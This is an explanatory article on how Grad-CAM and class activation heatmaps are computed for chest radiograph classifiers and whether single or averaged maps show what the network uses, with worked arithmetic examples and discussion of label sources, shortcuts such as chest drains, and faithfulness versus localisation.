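# Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest radiographs: how single and averaged maps are made, and whether they show what the network uses

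## Chest X-ray classifiers and the claims made for heatmaps

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Researchers often publish a heatmap (also called a saliency map) beside the network's prediction. The heatmap is a coloured overlay that scores each region of the radiograph for its part in the prediction. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes these scores from the network's last internal grids of values and from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to those values. Many papers present the heatmap as evidence of what the network uses. How far this is justified depends on how the network turns an image into a number, what data it was trained on, and which of several different claims the heatmap is meant to support.

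### From pixels to a flag

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet-121, a 121-layer design that chest X-ray researchers later adopted. Software shrinks a radiograph from roughly 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 224 by 224 before the network receives it. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image, each a 7×7 grid of learned weights. At every position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter, or channel, produces one feature map, a grid of values that are high where the pixels fit the filter's pattern. Later layers do the same to the feature maps before them, and pooling steps merge neighbouring cells, so the grids shrink from 112×112 to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7. The final 1,024 feature maps have 49 cells each. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels,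 a seventh of the image's width, though its value also depends on pixels well outside that block.

Then comes the pooling head. It averages the 49 values of each feature map, multiplies each average by a learned weight for the finding in question, and adds everything up. The total is the class score, or logit:

s = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Here a₁ is the average of the first feature map, w₁ is its weight for a finding such as pneumothorax, and b is a learned constant. A sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into a probability. A score of 0 gives 0.50 and a score of 2.2 gives 0.90. Each finding has its own weights and score, so the network can assign several findings to one radiograph.

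The averaging discards location. If a high value moves from the top left cell of a feature map to the bottom right, the average and the score stay the same. But the 7×7 maps still hold the positions, which heatmap methods use.

A decision threshold turns a network's probability into a yes or no: a finding counts as present if its probability is above the threshold. A finding counted as present is called a flag, whether or not the patient has the disease. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, set the threshold of a pneumonia network at 0.462, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of images. On their test radiographs, the network then flagged 81% of the pneumonia cases and correctly left 74% of the others unflagged. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model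 to detect pneumonia*, had screening in mind and set the threshold to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases.

Since thresholds differ, researchers mostly compare networks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network of Haupt and colleagues reached 0.859. An AUROC does not show which part of the image produced the ranking.

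### Labels without locations

Developers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tune it on labeled radiographs. The labels, which come mostly from written records, mark each finding as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For each radiograph, the training program compares the network's probabilities with these labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

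In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built a collection of chest X-rays at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that was at least ten times as large as any earlier public one. Their software searched the radiologists' written reports for disease names, then used grammatical rules to remove negated and doubtful mentions. They later expanded the list from eight findings to 14, and the larger version is called ChestX-ray14. To check the labels, they ran the software on reports from another source that people had annotated by hand. For pneumothorax, 90% of the labels it assigned were correct and it found 82% of the cases, but there were only 22 cases. The check compared the labels only with the text of the reports, so it could not detect labels that were wrong because the radiologist's report was wrong.

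Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, extracted labels from Stanford Hospital reports and kept a third label, "uncertain", for hedged wording. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is labeled uncertain in 12.8% of the training studies and positive in 6.8%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, a network trained to treat "uncertain" as present reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for one trained to treat it as absent. For evaluation, Irvin and colleagues used the majority vote of three radiologists on 200 studies and of five on another 500, rather than labels from the reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two text-mining tools on the reports of emergency patients at a Boston hospital.

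The exception is *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), for which 17 radiologists read the images themselves and drew boxes around local findings of 22 kinds. Three radiologists independently marked each training image. For the test images, two radiologists with more experience settled disagreements between the first readers.

| Collection | Where the images come from | Images | Source of the labels | Locations in the original release |
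|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 | Text mining of reports | Boxes on 983 images |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 | Text mining; radiologists for validation and test sets | None |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, US | 377,110 | Text mining with two tools | None |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 | Radiologists | Boxes for 22 findings |

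The right-hand column mostly reflects how much work labelling takes. Hospitals already hold hundreds of thousands of reports, and a program can process them overnight. Drawing boxes takes a radiologist's time, because the online crowd workers who outline cats and cars for other image collections cannot outline a collapsed lung. Wang and colleagues judged that boxing every image might be "completely nonviable for the time being", and had one radiologist mark fewer than 1% of theirs. Even the effort in Vietnam produced few examples of rarer diseases. A majority of the radiologists agreed on pneumothorax in only 58 of the 15,000 training images and 18 of the 3,000 test images.

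So researchers settled for weak supervision, in which the training labels are less detailed than the output they wanted. A label of 1 for pneumothorax doesn't include its location, so training rewards a high probability equally whether it comes from the diseased lung or from something else in the image. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and it can lie outside the patient's body. For example, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell almost without error which hospital system a radiograph came from, and pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the others.

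### Heatmaps beside predictions

Heatmaps appealed because they seemed to supply the locations that the labels lacked, without taking up more of radiologists' time. Wang and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of their heatmaps and compared them with the radiologist's boxes, which they had kept out of training. They argued that a heatmap is more informative than just stating that a disease is present. Nguyen and colleagues say that, for a radiologist, finding the abnormality on the image matters even more than naming it.

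The best-known early example is *CheXNet* (2017). Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH collection and reported that it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists on 420 test images. They gave AUROCs for all 14 findings, from 0.73 for infiltration to 0.94 for emphysema. They also printed class activation maps (CAMs), enlarged to the size of the radiograph and laid over it. A CAM is the sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by the pooling head's weight for the finding. Grad-CAM generalises this method to other kinds of network.

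They measured the classification carefully, but for the maps they gave six examples, captioned by one of the radiologists, and reported no count of how often the bright area fell on the disease. One caption, for a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube, reads in part, "The model detects the abnormal lung". This is a claim about what caused the prediction. A coloured patch over the right side of the chest cannot establish that, especially when the tube is in the same area and could also have influenced the prediction.

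The practice continues nine years after CheXNet. In July 2026, Haupt and colleagues showed Grad-CAM maps of eight patients, each with the original radiograph, the overlay and the network's confidence. They are more guarded than the CheXNet paper. They include false alarms and missed cases as well as successes, and they write that a plausible-looking map does not guarantee that the network attends to what matters clinically. A reader who looks only at the figures, however, will see much the same presentation as in 2017.

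### One flag, three questions

A hypothetical case helps to separate the claims. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube (or chest drain), which lets the air out and appears on the radiograph as a thin bright line. Suppose a patient has a pocket of air at the top of the right lung and a tube that enters lower down, between the ribs. The network gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.90, well above the threshold, and correctly flags the image. If painting over the air pocket leaves the probability at 0.90 but painting over the tube lowers it to 0.20, the flag depends on the tube.

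In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in an NIH test set had a chest drain. A drain is evidence that a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so a network that depends on it will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. It will also wrongly report a pneumothorax in patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the drain. Wang and colleagues print a sample report of a patient with a chest drain still in place and no pneumothorax.

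What should a good heatmap of the invented case look like? That depends on the question.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network's output depends on. A faithful heatmap for this flag is bright on the tube. The term and its counterpart, plausibility, have been used for longer in research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Testing for it requires experiments on the network, such as the painting-over described above, but does not require a doctor.

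Localisation is how well the bright area matches the disease that experts marked. Here, testing it requires an expert's outline of the air pocket. Two measures are common in the literature. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point lies inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the bright area and the outline, divided by the total area they cover.

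Plausibility is how sensible the map looks to a human expert. A doctor's opinion settles it, with no outline and no experiment.

Three possible maps of the same flag give three different sets of answers:

| Bright area | Faithful? | Localises the disease? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tube, where it passes between the ribs | Yes | No | No |
| The air pocket at the top of the lung | No | Yes | Yes |
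| The middle of the right lung | No | No | Yes, at a glance |

The map on the tube is the useful one for a developer because it exposes the shortcut, yet it would score badly if doctors rated it or if it were compared with outlines. The map on the air pocket would score best on both tests while hiding the shortcut. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that an explanation like this, convincing but unfaithful, may be the worst case. The map on the middle of the lung passes a quick check, which often covers only whether the map is on the correct side and inside the chest.

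A map can also localise disease correctly but seem implausible to an expert who has missed the disease. Irvin and colleagues show a Grad-CAM map for a patient with fluid in the lungs and report that it marks the fluid correctly. Two radiologists had read the same examination as negative or probably negative, so the map might well have looked wrong to either of them.

Researchers can also train a network so that its heatmaps fall on the experts' outlines, a technique called explanation regularisation. Better overlap after such training is a gain in localisation, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating it as evidence that the heatmaps better reflect what the network uses.

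None of the three properties shows whether the flag itself is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) points out that a confident false alarm, like a true one, comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest.

A map can have all three properties even when the network relies on a shortcut. In the invented case, the network could instead depend on the tip of the tube, which doctors often place at the top of the chest, in the air pocket. On a 7×7 grid, a single cell can cover both the tip and the air. The map is then bright where the network's evidence lies, its brightest point falls inside the expert's outline, and the doctor agrees with it, even though the flag still depends on the tube.

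## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for one radiograph

The pooling head averages each of the last feature maps and then multiplies the averages by its weights. Multiplying the maps cell by cell before averaging gives the same score and also produces a grid of values that shows where the score came from. This grid is the class activation map (CAM). Grad-CAM uses gradients to extend this method to networks with other kinds of head.

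### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAMs for everyday photographs. Write Aₖ(i,j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and wₖ for the head's weight for the finding. The CAM is then

M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

where Σₖ means adding up over all channels (1,024 in a DenseNet-121). A cell gets a high value if the feature maps that count towards the finding are high there. It gets a negative value if the feature maps that count against the finding dominate. Rajpurkar and colleagues used this formula for the CheXNet maps.

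If Z is the number of cells, the average of M over all cells is the class score s without its bias b. Multiplying by Z gives an exact identity:

Σᵢⱼ M(i,j) = Z (s − b)

For a 7×7 grid, a score of 2.2 and a bias of 0, the 49 values add up to 107.8. Each cell's value divided by Z is its contribution to the score, so the CAM is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* describes it. The original version has no factor Z because Zhou and colleagues added up the cells of each feature map instead of averaging them. They also set the bias to 0, since it had little or no effect on classification. A bias belongs to no cell, so it doesn't appear on the map. If the bias is strongly negative, a map can be positive nearly everywhere while the probability stays low.

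An example with a 2×2 grid and two channels shows the arithmetic. The bias is 0.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 (weight −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CAM | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid converts into a probability of 0.62. The CAM adds up to 2, which is the number of cells (4) times the score (0.5). The top left cell contributes 1 to the score, and each of the bottom cells subtracts 0.25.

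The way the head pools the feature maps also influences how much of an object lights up. Zhou and colleagues compared average pooling with a head that takes only the highest value of each feature map. They reasoned that an average rises with every part of the object that the network recognises, whereas a maximum rises only with the best one. The two versions of their network classified photographs about equally well. When the researchers drew boxes from the maps, the error rate was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with the maximum. (An error here means that none of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box.)

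A practical drawback of CAMs is that they require a pooling head directly after the last feature maps. Several popular networks of the time had other layers there, so Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a pooling head and retrained the networks. Most lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. DenseNet-121 already has a pooling head, so the CheXNet researchers only had to give it outputs for the findings they wanted to detect.

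### From head weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to get channel weights from a network without changing or retraining it. They used gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score changes when the value in that cell changes slightly. The full procedure, from radiograph to coloured overlay, has eight steps:

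1. Choose a class score s, such as the one for pneumothorax, and a convolutional layer with feature maps Aₖ. The usual choice is the last one.
2. Run the radiograph through the network, then compute the gradient for every cell of every feature map: gₖ(i,j) = ∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j). The software does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. Training uses the same technique to adjust the network's weights, but here they stay fixed.
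3. Average the gradients of each feature map into one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i,j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps: G(i,j) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j).
5. Set negative values to zero: L(i,j) = max(0, G(i,j)). This operation is known as a ReLU, for rectified linear unit.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between the cell centres with a smooth gradation.
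7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1: H = (L − min L) / (max L − min L).
8. Translate the values into colours, typically from blue for 0 to red for 1, and lay the result over the radiograph.

The calculation needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it takes little compute. It works for any output that changes smoothly with the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that caption photographs and to others that answer questions about them.

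For a pooling head, the gradients have a simple form. Raising one cell of feature map k by 1 raises that map's average by 1/Z, and this raises the score by wₖ/Z. It makes no difference which cell it was. Therefore

gₖ(i,j) = wₖ/Z in every cell, αₖ = wₖ/Z, and L(i,j) = max(0, M(i,j)) / Z

Grad-CAM is thus the positive part of the CAM, divided by the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues give a similar proof and note that rescaling the map removes the constant factor. In the 2×2 example, the channel weights become 0.25 and −0.125, the weighted sum is 1 in the top left cell and −0.25 in each bottom cell, and Grad-CAM keeps only the 1.

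For a standard DenseNet-121, a Grad-CAM heatmap made from the feature maps that the head averages is a CAM without its negative values. The gradients add no information beyond the head's weights. This result does not hold for feature maps from earlier layers.

In other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and then the averaging in step 3 is an approximation. If a feature map has a gradient of 1 in one half of the image and −1 in the other, its channel weight is 0 and it vanishes from the heatmap, however much it affects the score. (HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient.)

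### What dropping the negatives hides

Step 5 has the largest effect on what a reader can conclude from the finished picture. Consider three hypothetical radiographs with the same channel 1 as before but different values in the bottom row of channel 2:

| Channel 2, bottom row | Score | Probability | Sum of the CAM | Grad-CAM, top row | Grad-CAM, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
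| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 6, 6 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

At a decision threshold of 0.5, the network flags the first two but not the third, even though the three heatmaps are identical. The evidence in the bottom row against the finding decided the result, but the heatmaps don't show it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to remove negative values because they wanted the heatmap to show only evidence for the class. They argued that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, negative cells for "cat" probably belong to the dog. They tested this on the ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the bright area and counting how often the network's best guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box. The error rate was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it.

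That is a good reason to discard negative values if the aim is to locate objects, but a localisation test doesn't show that those values were irrelevant to the network's output. The argument about competing objects also doesn't carry over well to a chest X-ray classifier with a separate sigmoid for each finding. A negative cell in a pneumothorax map could mark something a radiologist would cite as evidence against a pneumothorax, such as a region where the lung visibly reaches the chest wall, rather than another disease.

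Selvaraju and colleagues describe a simple remedy in the same paper. Reversing the sign of the gradients before step 3 produces a map of the regions that lower the score, which they call a counterfactual explanation. For the second radiograph in the table, this map is 0 in the top row and 0.25 in both bottom cells. Printing it next to the ordinary heatmap would show both the regions that raise the score and those that lower it. A CAM with a two-sided colour scale, such as red for positive values and blue for negative ones, would do so in a single picture.

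Even without a ReLU, the colours can mislead. Rescaling the CAM of the 2×2 example from its minimum to its maximum turns 4, 0, −1 and −1 into 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. The top right cell, which has no influence on the score, gets a slightly warmer colour than the two cells that count against the finding. On a Grad-CAM map of the same radiograph, all three cells would be the same blue. The meaning of blue therefore depends on whether the software removed the negative values before rescaling.

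### Choices that alter the picture

The original Grad-CAM paper uses gradients of the score, before the network turns it into a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found software that uses the probability instead, which is often easier to access in a network that someone else has built. With a sigmoid output, the choice rarely matters. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every cell and so drops out in the rescaling. But p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1, from 0.09 at p = 0.90 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. If the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

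Some chest X-ray networks have a softmax output instead, which makes the probabilities of competing classes add up to 1. The network that Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, trained to tell men from women is an example. Here the choice does change the map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the relation between the two versions before the negatives are dropped. With two classes it reduces to

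G(probability of class 1) = p(1 − p) × (G(score 1) − G(score 2))

If a feature raises both scores by 3, the probabilities stay the same. The feature cancels out of the probability map but can be the brightest thing on the score map, which is a reason to use the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also generally favours probabilities, but makes an exception for Grad-CAM because it is prone to vanishing gradients. With two classes, the difference between the two scores has both advantages, because it gives the same map as the probability without the small factor in front.

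The choice of layer has a more visible effect. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its channels respond to whole objects or parts of objects and it still has a grid of positions. When they moved to earlier layers, whose channels respond to edges and textures, the maps located the object less and less accurately. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger changes where the grid shrinks. Lee (2021) adds in *Relevance-CAM* that the gradients become noisy in intermediate layers.

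Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, trained a DenseNet-121 to estimate the thickness of the heart's walls and the width of its main pumping chamber, the left ventricle. For all 3,667 test images, they made maps from every block of layers using LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that suits early layers better. Maps from the last block covered a broad area around the heart. Maps from the block before it were more concentrated and often lay on the left ventricle. Maps from the earliest blocks varied from patient to patient and sometimes highlighted pacemakers.

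All these maps come from the same network and the same predictions. If the paper had printed only the last block's maps, they would have supported the statement that the network uses the heart, and nobody would have asked about pacemakers, which are more common in patients with heart disease. Bhave and colleagues retrained the network without patients who had pacemakers or similar implants, and its performance did not change significantly. That experiment is better evidence than any of the maps, though the early-layer maps were part of the reason to run it.

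The size of the grid depends on the layer and the size of the input image. The last layer of a DenseNet-121 has 7×7 cells for a 224×224-pixel image and 10×10 for a 320×320-pixel image. On an original radiograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 430 by 290 pixels in the 7×7 grid and 300 by 200 in the 10×10 grid. If the radiograph shows a field 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide in the first grid and 3.5 cm in the second. Many lung nodules and the tip of a chest tube are much smaller than that.

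Zhou and colleagues found that a network located objects in photographs more accurately with a finer grid. Its localisation error was 43.0% with a 14×14 grid and 49.3% with the original 7×7 grid, although the original version was better at naming the objects. The grid may not explain the whole difference, because they also added a new layer and retrained the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that even a 14×14 grid failed to pick out the thin frames of bicycles.

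The finished heatmap doesn't show the grid, because interpolation removes the edges of the cells. A single bright cell in a 7×7 grid becomes a soft round patch 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the image's width. The patch's shape comes entirely from the interpolation, although it looks like a smooth measurement of something in the lung. Printing the map with visible squares would be uglier but would show its true resolution.

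Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell corresponds to the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust" but says it is roughly justified, because convolutional networks preserve the layout of the image from layer to layer. Still, a cell's value can depend on pixels well outside its square, so a bright patch at the edge of the lung may be partly due to the ribs or a marker beyond it.

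Step 7 scales the colours in each map to that map's maximum, so every heatmap with at least one positive cell has a bright red spot. In the 2×2 example without channel 2, a value of 4 in the top left cell gives a probability of 0.73. A value of 0.04 gives 0.5025, almost the same as for an empty image, but the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling.

Readers can therefore compare colours only within a single map. If a figure shows one patient with pneumonia and one without, both in full red, the colours don't show how strong the evidence was in either. The same applies to maps of two findings on one radiograph. Boxes drawn from heatmaps have the same weakness because the cut-off is usually relative. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%.

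*CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead scaled each CAM by the output probability, so that confident predictions looked brighter. A shared colour scale for all patients would be more informative. For a pooling head, the scale's units would also have a meaning, because each cell's value in the undivided sum G is the amount that cell adds to the score.

### Variants

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to improve maps of photographs with several objects of the same kind. They illustrate the problem with an 80-cell grid and three feature maps, in which a pattern occupies 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. Averaging then gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

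αₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i,j) max(0, gₖ(i,j))

In the illustration, coefficients c of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 give all three patterns a weight of 1.

Software calculates the coefficients as cₖ(i,j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i,j) Σ Aₖ), where Σ Aₖ is the sum of the feature map's values. Lerma and Lucas computed them for 10,000 photographs and found that they are nearly always close to 1/2. When the denominator is near zero, they become extremely large in magnitude, and one was below minus one million. Rescaling removes a constant factor of 1/2, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas also found programs that remove negative gradients and still call the result Grad-CAM, so the name in a figure caption isn't enough to tell which calculation the researchers ran.

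In a chest X-ray network with a pooling head, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell whether the pattern is there or not, so a small pattern gets the same channel weight as a large one and the original problem doesn't arise. Grad-CAM++ still removes channels with negative weights, which hides more than the ReLU in step 5 does. Suppose channel 1 is 4 in both top cells and channel 2 is 8 in the top left cell, with the same weights as before. The evidence for and against the finding cancels out in the top left cell, so ordinary Grad-CAM is bright only in the top right cell. Grad-CAM++ discards channel 2 before adding up the channels, so both cells are equally bright.

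LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, gives up the averaging altogether. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient, again keeping only positive gradients:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ max(0, gₖ(i,j)) Aₖ(i,j))

The method is meant to produce usable maps from early layers, which have finer grids, and to combine them with the coarse map from the last layer. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recommends the method for small or subtle features. It has no such advantage on the last layer of a network with a pooling head, because the gradients there are the same in every cell and the result is again Grad-CAM without the negative channels.

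A different change suits networks that estimate a quantity instead of naming a class. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate age from chest radiographs, with an average error of 2.1 years. They converted its output, which ran from 0 to 1, to a range of 12 to 102 years. Keeping only positive values would show what makes a patient look older but leave out what makes a patient look younger, so it would not help explain why the network estimated someone's age as 25. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with the absolute value: L(i,j) = |G(i,j)|. Their maps show where the evidence is but not whether it raises or lowers the estimated age. Two strong influences in the same cell can still cancel out, because the software adds up the channels before taking the absolute value. Zhou and colleagues had already noted that a CAM can be used for such tasks, and a CAM that kept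 both positive and negative values would show the direction of each cell's influence.

Applied to the 2×2 example and divided by their largest value, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Treatment of negative evidence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Kept | 1, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | Dropped after adding up the channels | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM | Dropped before and after adding up | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
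| Absolute value | Shown as if positive | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Reversed gradients | Shown alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Changing Grad-CAM's formula is not enough to make it work on vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches and represent each by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then exchange information between the tokens. As Cheng (2025) explains, a standard vision transformer has no pooling step at the end. It computes its output from one additional token, the class token, which has gathered information from the others. After the last exchange, the patch tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM at that point gives an empty map.

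The usual solution is to take the patch tokens just before the last attention layer and treat them as a grid. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a 320-pixel radiograph gave a 20×20 grid of patches with 768 channels each, and the researchers applied the Grad-CAM formula to these as if they were feature maps. This grid is twice as fine in each direction as a DenseNet-121's for the same image. But the score depends on the patches through an attention layer and further processing, so the identity for pooling heads no longer applies. The values on the map need not add up to the score, and a cell's value is no longer its exact contribution.

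## How averaged heatmaps are produced

A heatmap describes one prediction, and a paper has room for only a few heatmaps. An averaged heatmap is the cell-by-cell mean of the heatmaps of hundreds or thousands of radiographs, often only those above a threshold. Researchers use it to support general claims about a network, such as that it estimates age from the spine and the heart. The result depends on several decisions that researchers make before averaging.

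### The procedure

1. Choose the radiographs. Candidates include the whole test set, the true positives, or every radiograph to which the network gives a probability of at least t.
2. Choose one output, such as the score for pneumonia, and compute its heatmap for each chosen radiograph.
3. Rescale each map, for example to run from 0 to 1, or leave it in its original units.
4. Register the maps, which means warping them so that the same anatomy falls in the same place.
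5. Take the mean of the values in each cell.
6. Warp and average the radiographs in the same way, and lay the coloured mean map over this average chest.

Let S be the set of chosen radiographs, |S| their number, and Hₙ the heatmap of radiograph n after step 3. The averaged heatmap at position u is then

H̄(u) = (1/|S|) Σₙ Hₙ(Tₙ(u)), with the sum over all n in S

The registration Tₙ maps a position in the common template to the position of the same anatomy in radiograph n. Without registration, Tₙ(u) = u. If radiographs are selected by probability, S = {n : pₙ ≥ t}.

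The wording of step 1 matters because similar descriptions can refer to quite different sets of radiographs. Haupt and colleagues tested their network on 500 radiographs with pneumonia and 500 without. At their threshold of 0.462, it flagged 405 of those with pneumonia and 128 of those without. An average "for pneumonia" could therefore cover all 533 flagged radiographs, the 405 true positives, or all 500 pneumonia cases, including the 95 that the network missed.

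A softer alternative to a cut-off is to give confident predictions more weight. CheXpedition, by Rajpurkar and colleagues, scales its maps by the output probability. In an average of such maps, a prediction of 0.9 would count three times as much as one of 0.3.

Step 2 requires every radiograph's map to be computed for the same output. The figures of Haupt and colleagues instead show the map for whichever class the network predicted, so the map shows evidence for pneumonia if the patient was flagged and evidence for a normal chest otherwise. This is reasonable for single examples, but an average over the whole test set would mix two opposite kinds of evidence in the same colour.

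### The order of the steps

Suppose two radiographs have maps of two cells each, [4, −3] and [−3, 4]. The result depends on when the software deals with the negative values:

| Treatment of negative values | First map | Second map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped before averaging | [4, 0] | [0, 4] | [2, 2] |
| Dropped after averaging | [4, −3] | [−3, 4] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| Made positive before averaging | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | [3.5, 3.5] |

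All three averages would look the same after a final rescaling, because the two cells are equal in each. But if a third cell has a value of 1 in both radiographs, dropping the negatives before averaging gives [2, 2, 1], and dropping them afterwards gives [0.5, 0.5, 1]. The third cell is the dimmest in the first average and the brightest in the second. The first two cells each hold strong evidence for the finding in one patient and against it in the other, while the third holds weak evidence for it in both. Standard Grad-CAM drops the negatives from every map, so an average of finished Grad-CAM maps hides this disagreement.

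Rescaling has a similar effect. For the maps [10, 0] and [0, 1], the plain mean is [5, 0.5]. Dividing each map by its peak first gives [1, 0] and [0, 1], and their mean is [0.5, 0.5]. The plain mean shows where most of the evidence across the group lies, but a few radiographs with very high values can dominate it. The mean of rescaled maps gives every patient the same influence, including those whose maps contain almost no evidence before rescaling. Either can be sensible, but a caption should state which one the picture shows.

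A step gives the same result before or after averaging if it is linear and identical for every radiograph. Enlarging the grid by bilinear interpolation meets both conditions. Dropping negatives, taking absolute values and dividing by each map's own peak are not linear. Warping a map is linear, but the warp differs from patient to patient, so it has to be done before averaging.

One kind of average keeps an exact meaning. For a network with a pooling head, the values of a single CAM add up to Z(s − b). Averaging this identity over the chosen radiographs gives

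Σᵢⱼ M̄(i,j) = Z (s̄ − b)

where M̄ is the mean CAM and s̄ the mean score. The mean CAM thus divides the group's mean score among the cells, as long as the researchers keep the negative values and neither rescale nor warp the maps. In practice they usually give up this property, because unregistered chests blur together and the usual Grad-CAM software drops the negatives automatically.

### Age maps of healthy adults

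The best-documented average comes from the age network of Yang and colleagues. They used 66,643 radiographs of 47,060 adults who had a health check at a hospital in Taiwan. A screening network first removed all images with lung disease, injuries, signs of surgery or implants. The researchers set aside 6,664 of the remaining radiographs for testing.

The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each person, taking absolute values instead of removing negative values as is usual. A second network, built on the object detector YOLOv3, drew a box around the lungs. The researchers averaged the corners of these boxes over the test set to get a reference box. They then used moving least squares to warp each map so that the corners of its lung box matched those of the reference box, and averaged the warped maps and radiographs within five-year age groups. They call the results summarized activation maps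 and consider them more representative than individual heatmaps.

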